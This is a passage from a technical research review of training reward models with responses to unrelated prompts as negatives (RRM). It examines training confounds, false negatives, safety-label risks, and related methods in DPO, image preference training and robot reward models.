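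Srivastava and colleagues found a similar result in an indirect comparison. For each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, they sampled responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT and had the ordinary model, RRM and their own method, Crome, each pick one. GPT-4 then compared Crome's picks with the others. With 32 candidates, it preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9% of the time. Against RRM, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Crome's results against the two models were just as close to each other with 4, 8 and 16 candidates, so by this measure RRM was no better at picking responses than the ordinary model. The comparisons were not corrected for length, and GPT-4 may have given the ordinary model credit for longer answers. Together with Mao and colleagues' raw win rates, these results suggest that RRM's advantage in best-of-N may often be that it picks shorter answers of similar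 appeal.

RRM also made little difference on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. As the pool grew from 2 to 32 candidates, the attack's success rate on harmful prompts rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM. Srivastava and colleagues found that refusals of harmless prompts became slightly less common with both models. Both apparently favoured compliance over refusal to about the same degree.

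### The effect of extra training

In all three studies, RRM trains on more pairs than the ordinary reward model (2.4 million against 700,000 in the original study). This gives RRM an advantage that has nothing to do with unrelated responses, and none of the studies controls for it by training an ordinary reward model on as many pairs.

The pairwise Gemma-2-2B model gives the clearest sign that training length matters. Its ordinary version scored 46.74% on Reasoning, below chance, while RRM scored 79.38%. Removing spurious features is unlikely to have improved mathematics and coding by 33 points, especially as the ordinary Bradley–Terry version of the same model scored 79.34%. With about 60,000 pairs and batches of 256, the ordinary pairwise model got only about 235 updates, which may not have been enough for a small base model to learn to answer "A" or "B" reliably. RRM got between three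 and four times as many. Longer training therefore probably explains most of the 12-point gain in the pairwise model's average score.

Dataset size seems to matter less for the 9B model. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary pairwise model from the same base model as Srivastava and colleagues, using nearly 12 times as many pairs. It scored 80.61 on RewardBench, while Srivastava and colleagues' ordinary pairwise model scored 81.22. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different data and batch sizes, but it gives no reason to expect that another 1.7 million ordinary pairs would have raised the score by 3.54 points.

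The pattern of gains also suggests that the content of the new pairs matters. More training in general should help in most categories, whereas RRM improved most consistently on Chat Hard, where checking relevance to the prompt is most useful. A control trained on 2.4 million ordinary pairs would show whether the gains came from the content of the pairs or from the extra training. If that many labels were too expensive, researchers could instead shrink the RRM dataset to 700,000 examples, keeping a mixture of original and added pairs. Both reward models would then get the same number of updates, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the kind of pairs.

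### Accuracy and reliance

A reward model can become more accurate without relying less on a spurious feature. In the original study, the ordinary 9B model scored almost ten points higher on RewardBench than the ordinary 2B model, but it appears to have been more biased toward longer answers. With 64 candidates, it picked answers that were 29% longer, and its length-controlled win rate was 40.52%, compared with 47.32% for the 2B model.

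Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source is no better a measure of reliance on spurious features. Liu and colleagues found that chosen responses in UltraFeedback are longer on average, so a reward model that stopped using length would lose a clue to the labels. Yet in Srivastava and colleagues' rerun, RRM's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose slightly, from 74.55% to 75.20% for the pairwise model and from 74.60% to 74.75% for the Bradley–Terry model. RRM may have made up for the loss by judging the content better, or it may still have used length.

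reWordBench comes closer to measuring reliance, because it changes features of the text that shouldn't affect the ranking. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, since the original data weren't available. RRM raised accuracy on the altered items from 59.97% to 64.68% for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B-IT model, and from 61.48% to 65.69% for the Bradley–Terry version.

But a model that does better on the original items should also do better on the altered ones, so the drop between the two is more informative. For the pairwise model, RRM reduced the average drop between RewardBench and reWordBench from 21.3 points to 17.9. For the Bradley–Terry model, the drop was 17.7 points with ordinary training and 17.8 with RRM, so RRM made that model more accurate overall but no less sensitive to the changes. Many of these changes, such as typos and stray quotation marks, also differ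 from the shortcuts a model learns from preference labels, so a reward model could become less biased towards length without becoming more robust to these changes.

The RewardBench scores are also limited because the benchmark is old and, as Malik and colleagues note, lacks previously unseen prompts. A comparison on RewardBench 2 would show whether RRM's gains persist on harder, unfamiliar items. To measure reliance on length or formatting, researchers would still need to vary that feature and keep the rest of the answer unchanged, as in the tests with a planted prefix or emoji.

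## Are random negatives too easy, or sometimes wrong?

A response taken from a different, randomly chosen prompt may be so far off topic that the reward model learns nothing from rejecting it, or it may happen to answer the current prompt well, which makes its negative label wrong. Choosing responses that look more like real answers reduces the first problem but makes the second more likely.

### Pairs that the topic decides

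Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives the labelled winner. This strength falls quickly as the winner's lead grows.

| Winner's lead in points | Probability of the winner | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Training on one pair with equal scores changes a reward model as much as training on about 200 pairs in which the preferred response already leads by 6 points. If the model already scores any answer about eggs 6 points above an answer about tax law, a thousand more pairs of this kind change it about as much as five pairs with equal scores.

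Easy pairs also contain no information about quality, because a good answer about eggs and a poor one both beat the answer about tax law by a wide margin.

RRM's filter removes most of this waste by dropping contrastive negatives in which the winner already leads by more than 1.39 points. But it can only select from the pairs that random shuffling produces. If few of those pairs contain negatives that resemble plausible mistakes, the model gets little training on such mistakes beyond the original pairs.

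### Next sentences and dialogue

BERT, a language model from 2018, had a training task with this weakness. Given two passages, the model had to decide whether the second followed the first in the original text or came from a different document. *ALBERT* (2019), which describes a lighter version of BERT, replaces this next-sentence task with a sentence-order task. The wrong examples are two consecutive passages in reverse order, so the model can't use the topic to identify them. The table compares three versions of the same model. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages five language-understanding benchmarks.

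| Extra training task | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

The model trained on random passages learned to detect a change of topic, but it was no better at ordering passages than the model trained on neither task. The model trained on reversed passages did fairly well on both tasks, although none of its negative examples came from another document. The effect on the benchmarks was only about one point.

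Easy random negatives are less of a problem for RRM than for BERT because RRM keeps the original pairs, in which both answers are usually on topic. The random negatives only need to supplement those pairs.

Models that evaluate dialogue are a closer parallel, since they score a reply given the conversation before it. Developers usually trained them on real replies and random replies from other conversations. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder test called DailyDialog++. Annotators wrote five replies for each of 11,429 conversations that reuse words from the conversation but don't fit it. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and one bad reply offers the other speaker cake before the gym. *DRE* (2025) still uses the dataset to test dialogue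 evaluators based on language models.

The next table shows how accurately two evaluators separated fitting replies from bad ones, where random guessing would score 50%. DEB is a BERT model that Sai and colleagues first trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, and RUBER-Large is an older kind of neural network.

| Evaluator | Bad replies in training | Test with random replies | Test with written replies |
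|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.29 | 66.75 |
| DEB | Written | 86.24 | 82.04 |
| DEB | Both | 88.67 | 92.65 |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35 | 68.94 |
| RUBER-Large | Written | 63.99 | 90.49 |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.91 | 86.54 |

After training on random replies, both evaluators score 13 to 22 points lower on the written ones. More random replies would probably not have closed the gap. The Reddit training, which paired every real reply with a random one, raised BERT's accuracy from 72.65% to 84.16% on random replies but only from 58.10% to 59.82% on written ones. By contrast, a few hard examples made a large difference. When Sai and colleagues added written replies for just 100 conversations to DEB's training data, the share of written replies it recognised as bad rose from 45.6% to 70.85%.

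Hard negatives can introduce their own spurious features. The written bad replies average 13.8 words and the fitting ones 10.1, so an evaluator can do better than chance by scoring long replies lower. It can also learn to penalize replies that repeat words from the conversation. Either shortcut would help explain why RUBER-Large, trained only on written replies, did so poorly on random ones. Random negatives avoid this problem because the same response is preferred for one prompt and rejected for another.

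### Later steps as negatives

Similar choices arise with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that these models accept too many wrong steps. One cause is the training data. In PRM800K, a public dataset of annotated solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are.

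They rule out steps from other problems as negatives because these are often too easy, but they report no experiment that tests this. Instead, they use a later step of the same solution as a wrong next step. In the solution of a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is correct but out of place before the simplifications that lead to it. This increased the training pairs from about 26,000 to about 220,000 without new annotation.

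Agrawal and colleagues then selected pairs by nearly the opposite rule to RRM's. They discarded pairs in which the model scored the wrong step higher, reasoning that the model can't learn reliably from such difficult comparisons. In all 132,000 pairs they trained on, the correct step scored at least 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained in rounds, starting with the pairs that had the largest score gaps.

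The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, which tests how well a model judges individual steps. The last column is the benchmark's overall score.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.34% | 4.27% | 65.5 |
| 12,000 annotated pairs, in rounds | 60.58% | 7.20% | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs, each step judged separately | 67.00% | 6.00% | 65.6 |
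| 132,000 pairs, in rounds | 47.13% | 12.69% | 68.0 |

Adding the later-step negatives to pairwise training reduced the acceptance rate for wrong steps by another 13 points, but raised the overall score by only 0.7. The reduction is partly due to the model becoming stricter, since it also rejected more correct steps. Some of the new labels may have encouraged this by marking valid steps as wrong, because a solver can skip a line of algebra without making a mistake. This model also trained on 11 times as many pairs as the one trained only on annotated pairs, and there is no control for that difference.

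It is also unclear whether the later steps were especially hard negatives. The correct step led by more than 0.5 in 75,000 of the 132,000 pairs, about the same proportion as in the annotated pairs (7,000 of 12,000).

Results elsewhere are mixed. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step, the final model scored 0.6 points higher than the original on grade-school problems but 1.9 points lower on olympiad problems. When used as the reward for training a small policy, it raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 31.16% to 42.53% but lowered it on olympiad problems from 5.04% to 4.00%. The method therefore seems useful, but these results don't measure how much worse negatives from other problems would have been.

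A model's own mistakes are another source of hard negatives. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, minus the average change for wrong answers to the same problem. They sample four wrong answers from the model, or make them by changing an operator or a sign if the problem is so easy that the model keeps getting it right. Their method took 16% of the time needed to label steps by completing each solution many times, and it raised the trained model's PRMBench score from 38.8 to 58.8. The comparison changes the whole labelling method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

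### Answers to similar prompts

For ordinary reward models, the natural hard negative is a good answer to a slightly different prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built test pairs this way for the LLMBar benchmark. They took an instruction and found the most similar one in the same dataset, up to a similarity limit. A weak model's answer to the original instruction became the winner, and a better writer's answer to the similar instruction became the loser. The loser is often more polished, but it answers the wrong question.

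They next removed the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. GPT-4 chose correctly on 64.2% of the remaining 134 pairs, compared with 93.5% of ordinary pairs. Adding rules to the prompt, such as prioritising the instruction, raised its accuracy to 78.7%. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many of the mismatches but gave them too little weight, a criticism also made of reward models.

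RRM's consistent gains on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, where many pairs have the same form, suggest that training on random negatives helps with harder ones to some extent. The dialogue results also support this, since fine-tuning on random replies raised DEB's accuracy on written ones by seven points. Many errors remained in both cases.

Training data made to counter particular biases can have a larger effect. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that a judge built on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 51.2% on 160 test pairs covering six biases before training, 66.3% after training on the base data, and 85.0% with the OffsetBias data. Of the 30 extra pairs it got right with the OffsetBias data, 15 were in the "empty reference" category and only three concerned length. The base data had already raised accuracy on the length pairs from 23.5% to 76.5%. These results are therefore better evidence for debiased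 training data in general than for a particular remedy for length bias.

### When the "unrelated" response is a good answer

Hard negatives from similar prompts can be false negatives, which are acceptable answers labeled as bad. Zeng and colleagues warn that if two instructions aren't different enough, the answer to one may be correct for the other. They could remove such cases by hand because they needed only a few hundred pairs. Shen and colleagues capped similarity for the same reason when they built Contrast Instructions. Neither method guarantees correct labels for millions of training pairs.

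Random responses can be acceptable too, especially short or general ones. "Could you tell me a bit more about what you need?" is a sensible reply to many vague requests. Sai and colleagues excluded short replies that might fit anywhere, then had annotators check 500 random replies. The annotators confirmed 95% as irrelevant. Random replies should be acceptable less often for detailed instructions than for small talk, but this depends on how repetitive the dataset's prompts are.

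Suppose a customer service dataset contains k equally common kinds of request, such as password resets and late deliveries. Suppose also that an answer to one request is acceptable for another of the same kind 80% of the time, and never for a different kind. Two random prompts are of the same kind with probability 1/k, so 0.8/k of the contrastive negatives are mislabeled.

A filter like RRM's would raise this fraction, because a reward model's predictions are less certain when both answers are acceptable than when one is unrelated. The last column assumes that the filter keeps 90% of the false negatives and 30% of the other negatives.

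| Kinds of request | Wrong labels before the filter | Wrong labels after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 8% | 21% |

A varied collection of prompts would have few wrong labels even after filtering, but a company that trains on its own customer service logs could have many. If the company always chose the most similar prompt to get hard negatives, nearly every prompt would be paired with one of the same kind, and about 80% of the labels would be wrong.

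Using more negatives per prompt raises the risk that at least one partner's answer is acceptable. With 10 kinds of request, that chance is 15% with two partners and 71% with fifteen. In a softmax over all the negatives, the acceptable answer would probably score highest among them and so receive most of the gradient that lowers scores.

The effect of these labels on quality depends on the filter. Take two prompts that ask for the same thing, each with a good and a poor answer. Under either prompt, RRM makes four contrastive negatives:

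- The prompt's good answer beats the other prompt's poor one, which is correct.
- The prompt's poor answer beats the other prompt's good one, which is the wrong way round.
- One good answer beats the other good answer.
- One poor answer beats the other poor answer.

Without a filter, the first two cancel out with respect to quality, and the false negatives only dilute what the model learns from the original pairs. But suppose the first reward model gives good answers a probability of 0.85 against poor ones. The filter then drops pairs with the correct label, which is within 0.2 of the model's output, and keeps pairs with the reversed label, which is 0.85 away. The remaining pairs train the second model to prefer poor answers.

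The selection rule of Agrawal and colleagues would instead keep the correct pair and drop the reversed one. It would also drop the pairs most useful for correcting a bias, such as those where a long unrelated answer outscores a short relevant one. RRM's rule makes more sense if the prompts are varied, because most disagreements between the model and the labels will then be the model's mistakes.

### Unsafe responses

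Wrong labels can do more harm when the request is dangerous. RRM's labelling rules can rank working instructions for something dangerous above harmless text and even above a refusal. If the partner prompt is also dangerous, its chosen response may be a generic refusal, worded almost identically to the one that won the original pair. The new label then ranks the instructions above that refusal, contradicting the original label.

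This conflict should be uncommon. Based on Liu and colleagues' source sizes, the safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, makes up about 3.4% of the examples, so a dangerous prompt has roughly a 7% chance of getting at least one partner from it. The other bad labels don't require a second dangerous prompt. Because each example serves as a partner to two prompts, an unsafe rejected response is labeled the winner in four new pairs and tied in six. If all 26,874 rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, they would affect about 269,000 of the 9.8 million new pairs. The filter checks half of these affected pairs, and if all of those survived, they would make up almost 8% of the 1.7 million pairs it keeps. The true share must be lower, because not every rejected response is unsafe and not every affected pair survives.

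Both remedies that Liu and colleagues suggest have gaps. Screening the winners with a safety model would miss ties between safe and unsafe responses, because a tie has no winner. A simple fix would be to score both responses in a tie and drop the pair if only one is unsafe. An AI check against written rules could correct both kinds of label, but the suggested rules cover style and factuality as well as safety. A rule about style would bring back preferences that don't depend on the prompt, and an AI judge that favours long answers could restore the length bias that RRM is meant to remove.

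Bad labels were probably not the main influence on RRM's safety results. They should have lowered accuracy when the training data included the safety dataset, but RewardBench's Safety score rose by five points or more in three of the four comparisons with that data and was unchanged in the other. The largest fall came in a rerun on UltraFeedback, a general dataset. Closer attention to the prompt may have helped RRM distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, while the bad labels limited the gains. Retraining RRM without the mislabeled pairs would separate the two effects.

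A different kind of label, the tie, might have affected Reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that spurious features affect mathematics and coding less, but this would explain a lack of improvement better than the four-point loss they found with the 9B model. For the 2B model, they suggest that judgments of reasoning are partly independent of the prompt. Ties could then weaken the model's preference for sound arithmetic, because they train it to score a correct and an incorrect solution equally when the prompt is unrelated. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that reward models choose among solutions almost as well without the question.

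But when Mao and colleagues trained two other models on a sample of the same mixture, RRM's Reasoning scores rose slightly, so any harm from the ties must depend on the model or the training setup. RewardBench category scores for RRM without ties would show whether the ties caused the loss.

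## Does the idea carry over to direct preference training, images and robots?

RRM uses mismatched text to train a separate reward model. Other researchers have tried related methods for training policies directly on preferences, models that answer questions about images, and reward models that evaluate videos of robots. In each setting, the model's output should depend on a condition (a prompt, an image or an instruction), but with ordinary training it may depend too little on that condition.

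### An unrelated loser in DPO

DPO's implicit reward for a response, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, regardless of how probable it was at the start.

Suppose that, for a prompt about eggs, the reference model gives a poor answer a log-probability of −60 and an explanation of the sky a log-probability of −300. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so both responses have an implicit reward of zero. Whichever one is the loser, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient weight is half its maximum. DPO therefore treats the unrelated loser as being as hard as any other at first, although the policy would almost never write it.

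The policy can also fit this pair without changing its answers. With β = 0.1, lowering the log-probability of the sky explanation from −300 to −360 gives the winner a lead of 6 points and reduces the loss to 0.0025, but a response with probability e^(−300) already never appears in a sample. DPO's closed-form solution leads to the same conclusion, since the best policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). Even if the reward for the sky explanation were 10 points too high, its probability would only rise to about e^(−200).

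The reference model thus already keeps the policy on topic. An unrelated loser could still help through generalisation. For instance, making a long, heavily formatted answer about the sky less probable might also make the policy use less formatting in answers about eggs. It could also do harm, because each pair raises the winner's probability as well as lowering the loser's, and under RRM's rules even the rejected answer about eggs is the winner in four pairs.

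Tie pairs would have no effect at the start of DPO, because all implicit rewards are equal, so the tie loss is already at its minimum. If RRM's filter used the untrained policy's probabilities, it would keep every contrastive negative and drop every tie.

### Comparing responses across prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, extend DPO to pairs of responses from different prompts. Their method, RPO, arranges each batch as a matrix, with a row for each chosen response and a column for each rejected one. DPO uses only the diagonal, where both responses answer the same prompt. RPO trains every chosen response to beat every rejected response in the batch. The score for row i and column j is

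s_ij = ω_ij · β · [log(π(y_w,i | x_i) / π_ref(y_w,i | x_i)) − log(π(y_l,j | x_j) / π_ref(y_l,j | x_j))]

and the loss is the average of −log σ(s_ij) over the matrix.

RPO evaluates each response under its own prompt, so its pairs don't penalise a response for failing to match a prompt, as contrastive negatives would. They also preserve any spurious correlation in the data, because chosen responses are always preferred to rejected ones.

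Comparing across prompts also creates a mathematical problem, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only when both responses share a prompt. When the prompts differ, β log Z(x_i) − β log Z(x_j) remains. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts should have similar values of Z, so RPO can ignore the difference if it gives pairs of dissimilar prompts little weight. They set the weight ω_ij in proportion to exp(−d/τ), where d is the cosine distance between the two prompts' embeddings, and make each row of weights add up to one. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the most similar prompts.

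To test the weighting, they trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset. For each of 256 test prompts, GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answer with the dataset's chosen response.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26% |
| RPO, equal weights | 68.36% |
| RPO, 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs | 69.92% |
| RPO, similarity weights, unpaired data | 75.00% |
| RPO, similarity weights, paired data | 78.52% |

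For the unpaired version, Yin and colleagues split every preference pair and shuffled the responses, so a batch had as many winners as losers but usually no two responses to the same prompt. This version beat DPO in four of five comparisons across models and datasets, sometimes by less than a point. The paired version beat DPO in all five, including on AlpacaEval 2, where its win rate was 38.88% against 30.84%. That result is more reliable than those in the table, where the gap between DPO and paired RPO is 16 of the 256 prompts.

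Yin and colleagues conclude that only related prompts make useful comparisons. This is plausible, but their batches may have contained few related prompts. Each graphics processor handled eight prompts at a time, and the published algorithm doesn't group similar ones together. If the other seven prompts are all unrelated, at a distance of 0.9, then with τ = 0.5 the same-prompt pair gets 46% of the weight and the seven unrelated pairs share the other 54%. The version with fixed weights gave them only 20%, and it did worse than DPO.

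The weights also change the effective β, because they multiply the score inside the logistic function. In this example, the same-prompt pair trains with a β of 0.046 instead of 0.1. DPO's win rate rose as β fell, from 58.59% at 0.8 to 64.85% at 0.5 and 72.26% at 0.1. Since 0.1 was the lowest β in the comparison, a smaller one might have improved the win rate further. Running DPO with a β of about 0.05 would show how much of RPO's gain comes from the comparisons across prompts.

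### Changing the image

Preference training for models that read images may fail to make use of the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with the images removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers about images from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

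This resembles the test of deleting the prompts from a reward model's training data. But ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so removing the images might have made little difference even if they were useful. Still, the result shows that DPO's benefit in this experiment didn't depend on the images.

mDPO adds pairs that keep the question and the chosen response but change the image. With m_w the original image, m_l the replacement and q the question, the extra loss is

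loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | m_w, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_w, q)] − β log[π(y_w | m_l, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_l, q)])

Because the same response appears on both sides, any part of the implicit reward that depends only on the response cancels exactly. Length and formatting can't help the model tell the two sides apart, so it has to use the image. But for the same reason, these pairs don't directly reduce a preference for long answers, which the model can still learn from the original pairs.

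Another term, the anchor, is −log σ(β log[π(y_w | m_w, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_w, q)]). It trains the policy to make the chosen response more probable than it was under the reference model. The next table shows what each part contributes and how the choice of replacement image affects the result. The last column gives the percentage of answers on Object HalBench that mention objects missing from the image.

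| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | Answers with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image pairs (small crop) | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three, random image | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| All three, mild alterations of the image | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| All three, crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| All three, crop of less than 20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |

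Removing the image pairs lowers the score from 2.96 to 2.36. The image pairs also help much more with the anchor than without it. Alone, the image pairs add 0.22 to DPO's score and the anchor adds 0.08, but together they add 0.68. One possible reason is that without the anchor, the policy can satisfy an image pair just by making the response less probable under the wrong image, much as it can satisfy a DPO pair by making an unrelated rejected response less probable.

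Random images raised the MMHalBench score by 0.45 compared with DPO and the anchor alone, but left the share of answers with invented objects on Object HalBench about the same. Small crops reduced that share by 13 points. Rejecting a random image may only require recognizing that a description of a kitchen doesn't fit a beach, while rejecting a crop of the kitchen requires checking which of the objects are still visible. The second task is closer to what Object HalBench measures.

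Cropped images are always on the losing side, so the model might learn another shortcut, recognising cropping instead of comparing the image with the response. Random images avoid this because the same picture can be right for one response and wrong for another. The drop in invented objects suggests that the model did more than learn to detect crops, though some of the improvement may come from describing less. On AMBER, another test, Wang and colleagues found that the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 58.9% with DPO to 37.7% with mDPO, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4%.

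### Changing a robot's instruction

Reward models for robots estimate from a video how well the robot has carried out an instruction. Their training videos mostly show successful demonstrations, in which later frames are closer to completion. A model can therefore fit much of the data by raising its estimate as the video goes on, regardless of the instruction.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict task progress on a scale from 0 to 1. At frame t of a T-frame video that matches the instruction, the target is t/T. In 20% of training samples, the instruction is paired with a video of something else and the target is zero at every frame, so a model that only tracks time will get these samples wrong.

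But the reward model could learn to output zero when the video is unrelated and still track time when the video matches. Similarly, a text reward model can favour bold type only in on-topic answers. ReWiND also includes on-topic failures, which it makes by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed frames look as if it is letting go, so the target falls. Without these rewound videos, the rank correlation between the model's rewards and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56, even though the training data still included the mismatched videos. The ablation table doesn't include a model trained without the mismatched videos, so their separate effect is unknown.

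*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses mismatches much as RRM does. It takes two videos with different instructions, picks one of the instructions at random, and trains the model to prefer the video that belongs to it. The other video also gets a progress target of zero. Both videos are reduced to eight frames to keep length from becoming a clue.

With failed attempts left out of the data, adding comparisons between videos to progress training raised Robometer's rank correlation on new scenes from 0.31 to 0.54. These comparisons include rewound videos as well as mismatched ones, so the gain can't be credited to the mismatches alone. *RynnValue*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also trains on mismatched instructions, and its model outputs whether the video matches the instruction. It deals with the time shortcut separately, by sampling frames at irregular intervals and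 shuffling their order.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, did test leaving out the negatives. They keep each successful video and have language models write other instructions for which the robot's actions would count as a failure or only a partial success. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf or to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to show unfinished tasks. The reward model gives a score from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average error for a 4-billion-parameter model. RoboArena, one part of the benchmark, consists of real robot attempts that people scored.

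| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Adding the changed instructions to training reduced the error on the whole benchmark by 0.375. Much of this reduction may come from undoing the harm done by training on the original demonstrations alone, which all have the top score of 5 outside RoboArena. Training on them without negatives made the model worse than it was before any reward training, and adding the changed instructions brought it back to about where it started. The benchmark also contains changed instructions and shortened videos, so it favours a model that trained on them.

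On RoboArena, leaving out the added negatives made almost no difference. Failed attempts there usually show a robot trying to follow the instruction, and the training data already included such attempts with human scores. The added negatives evidently helped the model recognise mismatches but did not improve its judgment of real attempts. RRM's gains on RewardBench, which were most consistent on Chat Hard, show a similar pattern.

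*ProgressCompass* (2026) tested several robot reward models on mismatches between video and instruction, using 15 test cases. When the instruction came from an unrelated domain, the correct progress score was zero throughout, but three models were off by an average of 25 to 49 points out of 100. VLAC correctly gave zero but ended at −63.8 with the right instruction, so its zero doesn't show that it detected the mismatch. When the video matched the instruction but stopped early, Robometer was off by 32.7 points despite having trained on videos of other tasks, so rejecting the wrong task and detecting an unfinished one seem to be different abilities.

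### Random and similar negatives

Of these ablations, only mDPO's compares random with similar negatives while keeping the rest of the training the same, and similar negatives worked better. But more similarity isn't always better, since models trained with mildly altered images scored about the same on MMHalBench as those trained with random ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that mild alterations may not make an image clearly worse, in which case the response would still be correct and the pair would be a false negative.

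RPO with equal weights did worse than DPO, but using random images as negatives improved on training without image pairs. These results are compatible because the two methods use very different pairs. A random image contradicts the response, so learning to reject it teaches the model something about the image. When an RPO pair comes from two unrelated prompts, the responses don't contradict each other and their implicit rewards have no common scale. The poor result for RPO with equal weights is therefore weak evidence against random contrastive negatives.

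The robot experiments don't settle the question. Lee and colleagues combine clearly wrong instructions with near misses and don't report results for each alone. Although RoboReward was trained on near misses, in real-robot tests by Liang and colleagues it often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. A policy trained with Robometer, which takes its mismatches at random from other tasks, succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% for one trained with RoboReward. But the two reward models also differ in their data and training objectives. A fairer test would train one of them twice, once with instructions from unrelated tasks and once with near misses, and compare the two versions on real failed attempts.

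## Do other ways of removing spurious features do better?

Researchers have tested three other methods directly against RRM. One rewrites answers, one changes which training pairs the reward model learns from first, and one adds a separate measure of relevance. Each usually had a higher RewardBench average than RRM, by about 1 to 5.5 points. But in every case, the researchers who designed the competing method also trained the RRM baseline. Most of the lead came from Safety and Reasoning, not Chat Hard, where RRM's own gains over ordinary training were most consistent.

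### Rewriting the answers

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, starts by asking a language model which qualities matter in an answer to a given prompt, such as factuality or clarity. The language model then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities, changing as little else as it can. For example, it might turn "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" into "Two minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one". Crome marks the original as the preferred answer in that pair, or the rewrite if the language model has improved a weak answer instead.

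Both answers in such a pair are on topic, so the reward model has to judge their quality, which contrastive negatives don't require. But a rewrite can also change spurious features. A clearer answer is often longer, and these pairs could therefore teach the reward model to favour length again. Crome's ties, which put both the original and the rewritten pairs under unrelated prompts, are meant to prevent this. The total loss is

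loss = Σ −log σ(r_w − r_l) + λ Σ (tie loss)

The first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. The second sum covers the ties. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

They trained both methods on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. Each cell gives RewardBench accuracy for RRM, then for Crome.

| Base model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
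|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, pairwise | 82.54 → 87.84 | 71.05 → 72.30 | 74.70 → 87.14 | 87.27 → 94.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, Bradley–Terry | 83.46 → 85.46 | 69.15 → 65.83 | 73.13 → 84.05 | 94.35 → 95.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 82.04 → 83.15 | 64.80 → 61.73 | 75.27 → 82.23 | 90.86 → 92.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 78.20 → 80.81 | 59.65 → 58.66 | 72.43 → 78.92 | 82.66 → 88.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 66.23 → 70.69 | 43.75 → 50.00 | 47.64 → 55.14 | 79.38 → 85.42 |
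| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 66.95 → 72.45 | 49.34 → 53.62 | 50.07 → 60.00 | 73.42 → 83.45 |

Crome has a higher average than RRM in all six rows and gains at least six points on Safety in each. It does worse on Chat Hard in three of them. That makes sense, because Crome has no pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats a good answer to a different prompt, and many Chat Hard items have that form.

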